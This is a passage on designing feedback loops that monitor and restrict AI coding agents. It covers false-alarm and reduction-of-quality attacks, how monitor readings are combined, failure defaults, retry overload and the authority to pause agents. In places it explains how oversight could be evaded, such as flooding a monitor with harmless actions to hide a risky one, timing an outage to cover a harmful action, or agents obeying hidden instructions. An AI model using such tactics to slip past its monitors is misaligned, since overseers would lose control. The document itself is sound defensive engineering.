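Causing a false alarm takes less knowledge than hiding a violation, because the false readings don't have to agree with anything. The attacker may not need access to the monitor. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, check the files and search results a model reads, so a third party who writes that content can influence the risk signal.

Suppose a company's AI agent is investigating a break-in, and the intruder has left behind files full of attack code. A classifier might mistake the investigation for an attempt to write such code and move the agent to a weaker model. The intruder could thus reduce the defender's capability when it is most needed, just by leaving some files. If new alarms extend the restriction, it could last as long as the agent keeps finding such files.

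The release rule determines how much damage each alarm does. Under a tighten-only rule that cuts the coding agent's limit by 10 actions a minute at each alarm, accidental alarms stop the agent in about two and a half days, but someone who can cause an alarm every minute can stop it in four minutes.

One remedy is to treat what the agent reads differently from what it does. Suspicious content could lead the monitor to check the agent's next actions more closely, and the controller would restrict the agent only if those actions were also suspicious. This protects the investigator in the example, but it delays the response to an agent that is following hidden instructions. For irreversible actions, the closer check has to happen before the action runs.

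A flood of false alarms can also make a later violation easier to miss. Operators who see hundreds of them may raise the alarm threshold, and a threshold set to maintain a chosen alarm rate will rise automatically. Operators should therefore find out who or what caused a surge in alarms before they make the monitor less sensitive.

### Small disturbances that exploit the controller

An attacker can also leave the readings accurate and exploit how the controller responds to them. TCP senders, for example, slow down sharply when they detect lost packets and then speed up gradually. An attacker can send a short burst of traffic that fills a router's queue and makes many senders slow down at once. The link stays partly empty while the senders recover, and then the attacker sends another burst.

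In *Exploiting the Transients of Adaptation for RoQ Attacks on Internet Resources* (2004), Guirguis, Bestavros and Matta measured the damage done by "reduction of quality" (RoQ) attacks, which degrade a service without shutting it down.

| Test | Attack traffic | Legitimate traffic lost | Loss per unit of attack traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated link, tail drop | 44 packets a second | 475 packets a second | about 11 |
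| Simulated link, RED | 56 packets a second | 467 packets a second | about 8 |
| Real transfers from a local server | 0.45 Mbps | 3.98 of 8.45 Mbps | about 9 |
| Real transatlantic transfers | 0.37 Mbps | 4.48 of 8.08 Mbps | about 12 |

In the simulations, the attacker used about as much bandwidth on average as each of the 19 legitimate connections, so a search for unusually heavy users would not have found it. RED, the scheme that routers use to stabilise their queues, offered little protection. The attack increased the variation in delay from 8.5 to 37.5 milliseconds under RED and from 32 to 42 milliseconds under tail drop, so RED lost most of its advantage in steadiness.

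Senders could resist the attack by slowing down less sharply or recovering faster. But Guirguis and colleagues point out that the senders would then no longer share the link fairly, which the existing rule is meant to ensure.

Similar problems affect controllers that are more like an AI capability limit. *Reduction of Quality (RoQ) Attacks on Internet End-Systems* (Guirguis, Bestavros and colleagues, 2005) exposes weaknesses in admission control, which limits the requests a server accepts. *Assessment of Vulnerability of Content Adaptation Mechanisms to RoQ Attacks* (Guirguis, Tharp and colleagues, 2009) studies websites that serve lower-quality content when they are busy, much as an AI service might fall back to a weaker model.

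### The yo-yo attack on autoscalers

Cloud companies recommend autoscaling as a defence against floods of malicious requests, because adding machines keeps the service available, though at extra cost. Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides (2017), in *DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms*, showed that an attacker can both slow the service and raise the victim's costs by sending the requests in bursts. Each burst slows the service until new machines are ready. The attacker then stops while the victim pays for idle machines, and starts again once the autoscaler has removed them. They called this the yo-yo attack and demonstrated it on Amazon's cloud.

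In *DDoS and Cloud Auto-Scaling Mechanism*, the thesis behind that paper, Cohen Gadol (2016) calculates the effect on a website with ten machines. The attacker sends twice the site's normal traffic while active.

| Attack | How the autoscaler adds machines | Attacker's total traffic | Extra machines | Extra load on each machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant flood | All at once | 100% | 200% | about 0% |
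| Yo-yo | All at once | 50% | 166% | 100% |
| Yo-yo | One at a time | 50% | about 100% | about 30% |

The attack harms the faster autoscaler more, because the attacker can make it add and remove all the machines in every cycle. But the slower one takes three minutes to add each machine, so it needs an hour to add 20, and a real surge of visitors would overwhelm the site for much of that time.

In a small test on Amazon's cloud, both autoscalers added unnecessary machines and responded slowly during the bursts, and errors continued for a while after the attack ended. The thesis also calculates that an attacker could cost the victim as much as the flood would, with half the traffic, by preventing the autoscaler from ever releasing machines. Similarly, if an AI restriction has a timer that restarts after every alarm, an attacker could keep the restriction in place by repeatedly triggering alarms.

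Faster equipment helps only partly. In *Kubernetes Autoscaling*, Ben David and Bremler-Barr (2021) repeated the attack on Google's cloud using a third of the total traffic of a flood attack. They measured the average increases in response time and number of machines, each relative to its normal level.

| Attack | Extra response time | Extra machines |
|---|---|---|
| Flood on Kubernetes | 0.75 | 7 |
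| Yo-yo on Kubernetes | 1.15 | 5 |
| Yo-yo on ordinary virtual machines | 1.66 | 5 |

Kubernetes can start a new copy of a program in under 30 seconds, which reduced the slowdown. It still took about two minutes to add a machine when the existing ones were full, and it kept the extra machines for about ten minutes after removing the copies running on them.

### Defences for autoscalers and their weaknesses

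Cohen Gadol recommends adding machines quickly and removing them slowly. This reduces the slowdown but increases the cost, which can be limited by capping the number of machines. An AI loop that restricts quickly and restores slowly has a similar trade-off, but it loses capability instead of money. It protects well against dangerous behaviour but poorly against someone who wants to disable the agent. The designer can limit the damage by counting how often the loop restricts the agent. For example, after three restrictions in an hour, the controller could hold the agent at an intermediate limit until a person has looked for the cause.

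Software can also try to recognise the attack. Ben David and Bremler-Barr trained a classifier on response times, processor load and the number of machines. It was correct in about 94 percent of their tests and missed no attacks. But they had only 21 attack runs and a similar number of normal runs, and used just 30 percent of them for testing. The classifier also needs to observe at least three cycles, so if each cycle lasts 30 minutes, the attack would continue for an hour and a half before the classifier could identify it.

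Attackers can target a defence that withholds capacity. *SPARK* (Jiang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes an autoscaler that stops adding copies of a program when fewer than 85 percent of requests succeed. In a test where 20 percent of requests were malicious, it stopped at 8 copies, whereas a standard autoscaler went up to 15. This saves money during an attack, but if a genuine surge of visitors coincided with enough failing requests, the rule would keep the service too small for the visitors. Malicious requests that succeed would not trigger the rule.

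*Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) describes a defence that cuts the maximum number of copies of a service from five to one during an attack. It sends suspicious requests to decoy servers that don't scale, so the remaining copy should have less to do. But if its classifier wrongly detects an attack during a busy period, the service loses four fifths of its maximum capacity. Designers of such defences, including those for AI systems, should measure how much a false detection harms legitimate users as well as how much damage a correct one prevents.

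### Combining monitors when some may be false

When a controller uses several monitors, the method of combining their readings determines how much one false reading can change the result. Suppose five monitors score a harmless agent at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The average and the median (the middle value) are both 10. If the last monitor falsely reports 100 instead, the average rises to 27.6, which is above the set point of 20, so a controller using the average restricts the agent. The median stays at 10.

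If readings have no maximum, one false monitor can move the average by any amount. Nagaraj and Lee show that the median withstands false monitors as long as they are fewer than half. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the readings at each end, highest and lowest, and averages the rest. It works as long as the share of false monitors is smaller than the share discarded at each end.

Using the median instead of the average slows detection. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the variance of the median is π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the average. Each set of readings therefore provides less evidence, and the time needed to gather enough grows by the same factor. The half sampling interval in the detection-delay formula stays the same. For the coding agent with an escape time of 100 seconds, the total delay rises from about 47 to 73 seconds. The loop still acts in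 time on average, but its margin falls from about 53 to 27 seconds.

The median's variance is 1.57 times the average's when there are many monitors, but only about 1.43 times with five and 1.35 times with three. The gap also shrinks when monitors share errors, because a shared error affects the median and the average equally. With five monitors and a correlation of 0.5, the median's variance is only about 7 percent higher. But monitors that read the same log can all give false readings together, so the designer should count independent sources of evidence when checking that fewer than half could be false.

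The median can also suppress a correct warning. If only one monitor checks which files the agent deletes, and it reports 90 while the others report 10, the median is 10. The controller can't tell from the scores alone whether the 90 is correct. Nagaraj and Lee describe this as a choice between using every monitor's evidence and discarding the extreme reports that an adversary would forge.

The same conflict arises when monitors vote on whether to restrict an agent. The table assumes five monitors, each of which would detect the violation if it were honest.

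| Votes needed to restrict | False monitors that can restrict a harmless agent | False monitors that can hide a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two numbers add up to six in every row, so making a rule harder to abuse in one direction makes it easier to abuse in the other. One vote might be enough to hold a payment for a minute, but suspending an account for a week should require several.

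### Protecting the sources and limiting their influence

A cryptographic signature lets the controller confirm that a reading came from the right monitor and that nobody changed it on the way. It doesn't help if the monitor was reading a false log. Cryptographic protection can also slow the loop, and Anand and colleagues warn that the added delay can make a control system unstable. A few milliseconds would make no difference to a loop that takes one reading a minute, but the delay could matter if the controller checks every action or has to wait for a slow verification service.

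Independent measurements make false data harder to construct. Anand and colleagues roughly measure the difficulty of an attack by the number of components an attacker would have to compromise. For the coding agent, the designer can count how many logs someone would have to falsify to lower the score without causing a mismatch.

Unpredictable sampling times make it harder for an attacker to act just after a reading. Unpredictable release times help less, because the attacker can often tell when a restriction has ended. Cohen Gadol could infer from a service's response time whether its autoscaler had added machines. An AI product that tells users when it has switched models, as it should, also reveals when a restriction has ended. The loop therefore needs to be safe even if an attacker knows its current state.

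A cap on each source's influence still works if the other protections fail. For example, the controller could let any one source lower the coding agent's limit by at most 10 actions a minute, and require agreement from most sources before raising it. One false source could then slow a harmless agent from 40 actions a minute to 30 but could not stop it. However, the agent would also continue at 30 if only one source detected a real violation. To reduce this problem, the controller could let the monitor that reads deletion targets act alone to revoke the agent's permission to delete, since a false alarm would then interrupt only deletions.

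### When the readings disappear

An attacker may find it easier to stop a monitor's readings, for instance by giving it more material than it can process, than to falsify them. The designer has to decide in advance how the loop responds when readings stop. A fail-closed loop restricts the agent, so anyone who can interrupt the monitor can also stop the agent, a form of denial of service. If the loop fails open instead, the same interruption lets the agent continue without the monitor's protection.

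Reliability figures can make a fail-open default look safer than it is. A monitor that works 99.9 percent of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. In that time, an agent that takes 40 actions a minute will take about 21,000. If one action in a million is harmful, the chance that an accidental outage coincides with a harmful action is about 2 percent a year. But someone who interrupts the monitor to hide a harmful action will time the outage to coincide with it.

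The best default depends on what the agent can do, so a single setting for the whole agent is rarely right. The coding agent and the agent investigating a break-in could use these:

| Capability | Default when readings stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files in the project | Continue | Reading changes nothing |
| Editing files in the project | Continue at 10 actions a minute for ten minutes, then stop | The user can restore earlier versions |
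| Deleting data, making payments or sending emails | Stop at once | Nobody may be able to undo the action |
| Blocking an intruder's connections | Continue and alert a person | Stopping would help the intruder |

The restriction should apply even without a command from the monitor, since a failed monitor can't send one. The enforcement program can grant each permission for a short period, such as a minute, and renew it only when a fresh reading arrives. If the readings stop, the permission expires and the default takes effect.

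Any grace period should also have a daily limit that counts all outages together. If the ten minutes restarted after every outage, someone could interrupt the monitor for nine minutes at a time and the agent would never have to stop editing.

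## Testing the loop under load and alongside other controllers

Designers mostly set gain, thresholds, hold times and defaults using calculations that treat one problem at a time, but a live loop faces several at once. If many agents misbehave together, the monitor has the most work to do, so its readings arrive late just when the controller needs them. Designers can only find such combinations by testing the whole loop.

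### Six tests for the coding agent

The loop under test uses the integral rule with a controller gain of 0.1, which gives a loop gain K of 0.2 on ordinary risky work. The monitor takes one reading a minute, and each arrives a minute late. A separate cumulative-sum alarm cuts off the agent's network access for at least ten minutes when it fires. The tests run in an isolated environment where risky actions do no real damage.

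| Test | What to record | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Log the open-loop response | How far and how late the score follows the limit | At most 2.5 points for each action per minute |
| Apply a step in risk | Peak score, settling time, risky actions, harmless work withheld afterwards | 90 percent of the excess gone in 7 to 13 minutes, with losses the operator can accept |
| Add delay | The longest delay at which swings still die away | At least three minutes more than the slowest delay under load |
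| Inject noise and drop readings | Switches per hour, changes in the limit during gaps | At most four false alarms in 24 hours, and no gap raises the limit |
| Overload the monitor | Delay, queue length, attempts per refused action | Total delay stays at or below four minutes |
| Remove the overload | Time until delays and limits return to normal | Recovery without a restart, within twice the calculated time |

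The open-loop test repeats the measurement the designer used to choose the gain, with the controller switched off. With a one-minute delay, K can rise to 0.25 before the loop overshoots, so the score may respond by at most 2.5 points for each action per minute. Work that produces a stronger response needs a lower gain.

The step test switches the agent from harmless work to entirely risky work. The score jumps to 80 at any gain, because the first risky minute is over before the controller can respond. If a score of 80 is already dangerous, only a check before each action will help. The calculated excess falls below a tenth of its initial size in minute nine. A measured time between 7 and 13 minutes means the score's response is within about 25 percent of the expected value. A time under 7 minutes is also a failure, because it suggests that K is higher than the designer thinks.

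Even a loop that settles on time lets the agent take about 243 risky actions in the first ten minutes, compared with the 100 it would take at the set point. The operator has to decide whether that many is acceptable. When the agent returns to harmless work, it needs another 23 minutes to regain full speed, and the loop prevents about 340 harmless actions during that time. If this happened once a day, a busy agent would lose 0.6 percent of its work.

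The designer finds the delay margin by repeating a small step in risk, delaying the readings longer each time. A large step would push the limit to zero and hide whether the swings are growing. According to the stability formula, swings die away at delays of up to seven minutes and persist at eight or more. Near that boundary each swing lasts about half an hour, so every trial has to run for several hours. The criterion allows a delay of four minutes under load because the loop would still be stable at that delay even if the score responded 1.7 times as strongly as expected.

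The noise test runs for 24 hours with a harmless agent. The cumulative-sum alarm should give a false alarm every 930 minutes on average, or about 1.5 times a day. If it works as designed, the chance of five or more false alarms in a day is 2 percent, so five would be good evidence that the noise is worse than the designer assumed. Four false alarms, each followed by a release, would make eight switches in the day, or one every three hours.

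A realistic rate of missing readings is harder to choose. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a survey by the monitoring company Datadog in which 5 percent of calls to language models returned errors. If a monitor lost 5 percent of its readings independently, two in a row would go missing about every seven hours and three in a row about every six days. Real failures tend to cluster, so the designer should also shut the monitor down for ten minutes during the test and confirm that permissions expire without a command from it.

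### How retries slow the monitor

Agents often repeat a call that a gate has refused. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a system that checks agents' tool calls against formally verified rules. When the system refused calls without explanation, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions, or about 1.9 attempts per action. When the system explained what was missing, the average fell to 1.4. Across all the models tested, explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719.

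These repeats can overload a monitor that has enough capacity on an ordinary day. Consider two coding agents that share a gate and a monitor. The gate applies fixed rules and answers at once, while the monitor, a slower language model, scores every attempt, including the refused ones. It can score 100 attempts a minute, and the agents start 80 new actions a minute between them. If the gate refuses half of those actions and the agents try each refused action 1.9 times, the monitor receives 116 attempts a minute:

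80 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.9) = 116.

The queue then grows by 16 attempts a minute. The total delay rises from one minute to four after 19 minutes. After 44 minutes it reaches eight, and a loop that passed every test at normal load starts to oscillate. With explained refusals and 1.4 attempts each, the monitor would receive only 96 attempts a minute and would keep up.

The controller will lower the agents' limits during this time, which relieves the queue, but it will be using old scores. Delay that depends on load therefore makes the loop least stable when the riskiest work is under way. The overload test should use agents that retry, because a fixed stream of test calls would not reproduce this effect.

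A simple remedy is to slow the agents whenever the monitor's queue grows. In this example, the agents would settle at about 69 new actions a minute, 14 percent below their normal pace, and the monitor would receive the 100 attempts it can handle. The monitor could also score each agent's newest minute first, so that the controller gets fresh readings, and the older minutes later. It shouldn't discard the older minutes, because an agent could then hide a risky action by flooding the monitor with harmless ones.

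Retries can also do direct damage, because after a timeout the agent can't tell whether the action failed or only the reply was lost. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents that retried without checking often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Checking the state of the outside system first made this less common. During the overload test, the designer should therefore count duplicate payments, messages and database changes as well as measure the delay.

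### Overload that outlasts its cause

A queue normally shrinks once the extra load has gone, but in a metastable failure the system's response to the overload keeps it overloaded. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* examined 22 such failures at 11 organisations and found that metastable failures had caused at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade.

In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. A client that gets no answer within five seconds tries again, up to five times. They raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. The server was still overloaded when the simulation ended half an hour later if its queue had room for 150 requests, but it recovered if the queue had room for only 35.

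The timeout explains the difference. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so by the time the server answers a request, the client has timed out and sent another. If every request times out, five new requests a second become 30 attempts a second, three times what the server can handle. A queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, before the timeout, so although the server rejects requests that don't fit, the ones it accepts get useful answers.

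The same calculation applies to the coding agents' monitor. If the program that requests a score times out after 30 seconds, a monitor that scores 100 attempts a minute should hold fewer than 50 in its queue. With a longer queue and two retries per request, 80 requests a minute could become 240, and the monitor would stay overloaded after the agents returned to harmless work. A retry budget, which caps retries as a share of all requests, would prevent this. A 10 percent budget would limit the monitor's load to 88 requests a minute.

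Language model servers do fail in this way. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), a language model server received a burst of extra load and was then observed for 12 minutes. Service recovered after eight or nine minutes with retries off, but with retries on, none of the calls made during those 12 minutes succeeded. Cancelling timed-out attempts raised the success rate to between 13 and 38 percent, depending on the model. The experiment didn't involve a risk monitor, but a monitor that runs on a language model depends on the same kind of server. The OpenAI Python library retries twice by default, so a designer may be using retries without knowing it.

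*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces metastable failures to components whose corrective actions disturb one another. In its model of a retry storm, the server wastes capacity on requests it has already served. Making clients wait longer after each failed attempt fixes the problem but slows some requests. Serving original requests before retries fixes it without that slowdown.

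They also describe an oscillating failure at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager monitored regular signals from its active servers. When a server stopped sending them, the manager put it to sleep and woke a replacement. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones became too busy to send their signals, so the manager put them to sleep as well. Servers went to sleep at once but took longer to wake, so the replacements joined an even smaller group and were soon overloaded too. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed ones had recovered.

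The remedy is to delay the harmful step until the helpful one has taken effect:

delay before sleep > time to wake a server + time allowed for a missing signal.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that a manager with this rule recovers, assuming that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. An operator who runs several copies of a monitor could use the same rule. If a new copy takes two minutes to start and the manager waits 30 seconds for a reply, the manager should keep a slow copy running for more than two and a half minutes before shutting it down.

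The recovery test should start from the worst state the overload test produced. With a backlog of 600 attempts and spare capacity for 20 a minute, the monitor should catch up in half an hour. If the queue hasn't cleared after an hour, something is probably sustaining the overload, and waiting longer may not help.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how an automatic safety mechanism removed working equipment from service on 19 and 20 October 2025 (Pacific time).

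| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | A software fault deletes the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services need |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the addresses, but the system that manages physical servers collapses under its backlog |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting parts of that system |
| 5:28 am | New virtual machines start to launch again, but another backlog delays their network settings |
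| 6:52 am | AWS detects that load balancers' health checks are failing |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic failover, and the connection errors stop |
| 2:09 pm | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

The server management system had entered a metastable failure. It had to renew its connection to each physical server within a time limit, but it had so many to renew that attempts expired unfinished and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation and finally resolved it by restarting machines to clear the queues.

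Load balancers distribute traffic among machines, using health checks to decide which ones should receive it. During the outage, the health-checking system brought new machines into service before their network settings had arrived. Some checks failed even though the equipment was healthy, then succeeded the next time. The load balancers removed the equipment after each failure and restored it after each success. These repeated changes increased the load on the health-checking system, which delayed the checks and triggered an automatic failover that took whole groups of machines out of service. Some applications were left with too little capacity.

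The health checks formed a closed loop with false readings, delay that varied with load, and no effective limit on how much capacity they could remove. AWS announced a "velocity control mechanism" that will limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. It also planned to limit incoming work based on queue length and to regularly test how the server management system recovers.

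An AI operator could limit how many agents a monitor may restrict in a short time. If 1,000 harmless agents each set off one false alarm every 930 minutes, there would be about 11 alarms every ten minutes. Fifty alarms in ten minutes would almost certainly have a common cause, such as a faulty monitor or a widespread attack. The controller could then stop adding full restrictions, hold the remaining agents at an intermediate limit and call a person.

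The cap has a drawback that AWS's doesn't, because 50 agents following the same hidden instructions might all need to stop, whereas removing a healthy machine is nearly always a mistake. The cap should therefore apply only to limits on ordinary work, and the gate should keep blocking irreversible actions no matter how many alarms there are.

Operators also need a way to freeze the controller without shutting down the monitor, as the AWS engineers did when they switched off automatic failover. Restoring capability gradually matters too. AWS began relaxing its limits on new requests at 11:23 am and didn't finish until 1:50 pm.

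### Several controllers on one agent

A deployed agent usually has more than one controller. A gate checks each call, an account-level limit responds to repeated alarms, a person reviews difficult cases, and an operator can pause everything. These controllers can each pass their own tests and still fail when they run together.

Suppose one controller lowers the coding agent's action limit and another adds a pause between actions. Both read the same score, and each has a loop gain of 0.2. With a four-minute delay, a single controller is stable up to a gain of 0.347, so each would pass a stability test on its own. Together they have a gain of about 0.4, which is above that limit, so the agent's pace oscillates.

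*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* provides a way to think about such combinations. It treats stability as a budget that delay, adaptation and switching all draw on. In its simulations, the remaining margin is

λ = γ − Lρ − βτ − ln(ν)/T.

Here γ is the rate at which a disturbance dies away when nothing else changes. The next two terms are the reductions in λ caused by adaptation at a rate ρ and by a total delay τ, where L and β are the system's sensitivity to each. In the last term, T is the average time between switches, and ν is the largest factor by which one switch can increase the mathematical measure of the disturbance. The system is stable if λ is positive.

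| | Stable example | Unstable example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural recovery, γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 (0.03 s) | 0.500 (0.20 s) |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 (every 4 s) | 1.971 (every 0.4 s) |
| Remaining margin, λ | +0.217 | −4.662 |

The simulated system switched between two modes that were each stable on their own. It settled in the first example and diverged in the second. But the second example exceeds the budget several times over, so it doesn't show how accurate the formula is near the limit.

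A more informative result concerns the minimum time between switches. Without adaptation, that time is

T > ln(ν)/(γ − βτ).

With the simulation's values, this gives 1.3 seconds with no delay, 2.2 seconds with a 0.1-second delay and 7.2 seconds with a 0.2-second delay. At about 0.24 seconds, the delay uses up the whole budget, and the formula can't guarantee stability however rarely the system switches. In the simulations, the boundary was close to the predicted 1.3 seconds without delay and rose as the delay increased.

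A hysteresis band can enforce a minimum time between switches, because the score takes time to cross it. That time is at least the band's width divided by the score's maximum rate of change. This offers little protection for the coding agent, whose score can jump by 70 points between two readings and cross an eight-point band at once, so an explicit hold time is more reliable.

The theory's stability condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails it may still be stable. According to the paper, the constants may be hard to estimate for language models, and different controllers may govern the different terms. In that case, no controller can check the whole budget alone, so someone has to be responsible for the budget across all of them.

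Separating the controllers' time scales makes the problem easier. If a fast controller settles before a slower one acts, the slower one can treat it as part of the system. For physical systems, Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend using a language model as a slow supervisor above a fast controller that engineers can prove stable. The supervisor waits at least the length of one model call between changes, and its last settings stay in force if a call fails. A risk monitor should keep old settings only briefly, though, for the same reasons that apply to any missing reading. Du and Chan describe the lack of formal stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop as the field's central open problem.

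The coding agent's action limit takes up to 23 minutes to settle, so an account-level limit could wait about five times as long, or two hours, between changes:

| Controller | What it responds to | Shortest time between changes | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action gate | One call | None, since each verdict stands alone | The user, for that call |
| Action limit | The latest score | One minute | The controller |
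| Account-level limit | Several hours of alarms | Two hours | A reviewer |
| Operator's pause | Any sign of serious trouble | Until someone lifts it | A named person on duty |

The waiting time applies to routine changes, and the emergency stop must stay immediate. When limits conflict, the strictest should apply. Claude Code illustrates why precedence needs to be explicit. A user's permission rules take effect before auto mode's classifier, but Anthropic sets aside rules so broad that they would let commands skip the classifier.

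Human review also has limited capacity. Repeated blocks bring back Claude Code's manual prompt, so the gate's errors add to reviewers' work. If a central team answered these prompts for 1,000 harmless agents, and about every two hours each agent reached the 20 false blocks that trigger one, the team would receive about 480 prompts an hour. At 30 seconds each, answering them would occupy four people full-time.

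People may contribute more if they review less often. Hyrax cites Anthropic data in which users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. This difference is a good reason to test human review of plans, though it doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully, because the plans may be worse than individual actions.

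After testing each controller alone, the designer should repeat the step, delay and overload tests with all of them switched on. The designer should also test the operator's pause separately, in the middle of a busy session. The pause passes if neither the agent nor any program it has started takes another action.

### Who can restrict the agent

A controller can also fail because nobody clearly has the authority to use it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied safety methods from industries such as aviation to a coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company. They reconstructed the company from public documents, including safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

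The documents describe an ability to pause, restrict or reroute a model when confidence in it drops, but don't name who would do this or explain what information would prompt the decision. They do name an executive who can expand deployment by approving temporary internal use before a full audit, but Carlucci and colleagues found no counterpart with the authority to reduce it. They acknowledge that such a person may exist inside each company, but outsiders can't verify this.

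Delay was the other main problem. The reconstructed company has the same review delay of about 30 minutes as OpenAI's monitor for its internal agents, which is enough time for the coding agent to take another 1,200 actions. Because the monitoring runs after the session, a risk score may also arrive after colleagues have already merged the agent's code. Carlucci and colleagues list several ways in which a correct decision to stop the agent could come too late:

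- The reviewer recognises the danger but has to wait for approval.
- Each controller assumes that another is dealing with the problem.
- The important alert is buried among routine ones.
- The stop command has to pass through someone else.
- The agent stops, but a program it started keeps running.

One proposal is to have the system slow the agent or hold back its output whenever the agent works faster than its overseers can respond. This is the same remedy as slowing the agents when the monitor's queue grows, but applied when the people who review alerts fall behind.

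The analysis identifies possible failures but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Language models helped generate and group the scenarios, and other analysts might have drawn the system differently. The analysis is useful in practice as a source of tests. For instance, a designer could run an unannounced drill by sending a realistic alert at night and measuring the time until the agent stops. Carlucci and colleagues also recommend tracking the time from alert to intervention, the share of activity that monitors cover, and the number and age of exceptions to permission rules, since all these can worsen gradually without any single failure.

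### Simulation, replay and staged deployment

No single kind of test can cover all of this. Isaacs and colleagues use a sequence of methods that become more realistic but slower. A mathematical model gives results in seconds, a simulation in minutes and an emulation on real servers in hours. They use the faster methods to search thousands of settings for dangerous ones, and the slower methods to check a few. In their emulation, retries made up a 20 percent larger fraction of requests after the surge than in the simulation, for reasons they hadn't yet found. They think the earlier steps have little practical value until a test on the real system confirms the results.

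| Method | What it can establish for an AI loop | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Which gains, delays and queue lengths lead to oscillation or lasting overload, if its assumptions hold | How a real agent responds to a restriction |
| Replay of recorded sessions | The monitor's error rates, processing time and behaviour under recorded peaks in load | How the agent would have acted after a different decision |
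| Staged deployment | How real agents, users and reviewers respond to the loop | The rate of very rare failures |

Staged deployment usually begins in shadow mode, as the trial of Anthropic's weapons classifier did. The operator then lets the controller act on a small share of agents, ideally chosen at random so that the rest provide a fair comparison.

A small trial can easily miss problems that depend on load. If 10 percent of the agents use a monitor sized for all of them, its queue will stay almost empty, and the loop will pass even if it would fail at full deployment. The operator can correct this by giving the trial only 10 percent of the monitor's capacity.

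Rare failures take a lot of observation to detect. If 100 agents run for a week without a lock-up, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about one in 233 agent-days. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 agents could still have about four lock-ups a day. The operator should expand in steps and decide in advance which results would send the loop back to shadow mode. A change of model, monitor or typical task can alter how the score responds and how many retries occur, so any such change is a reason to repeat at least the open-loop, delay and overload tests.
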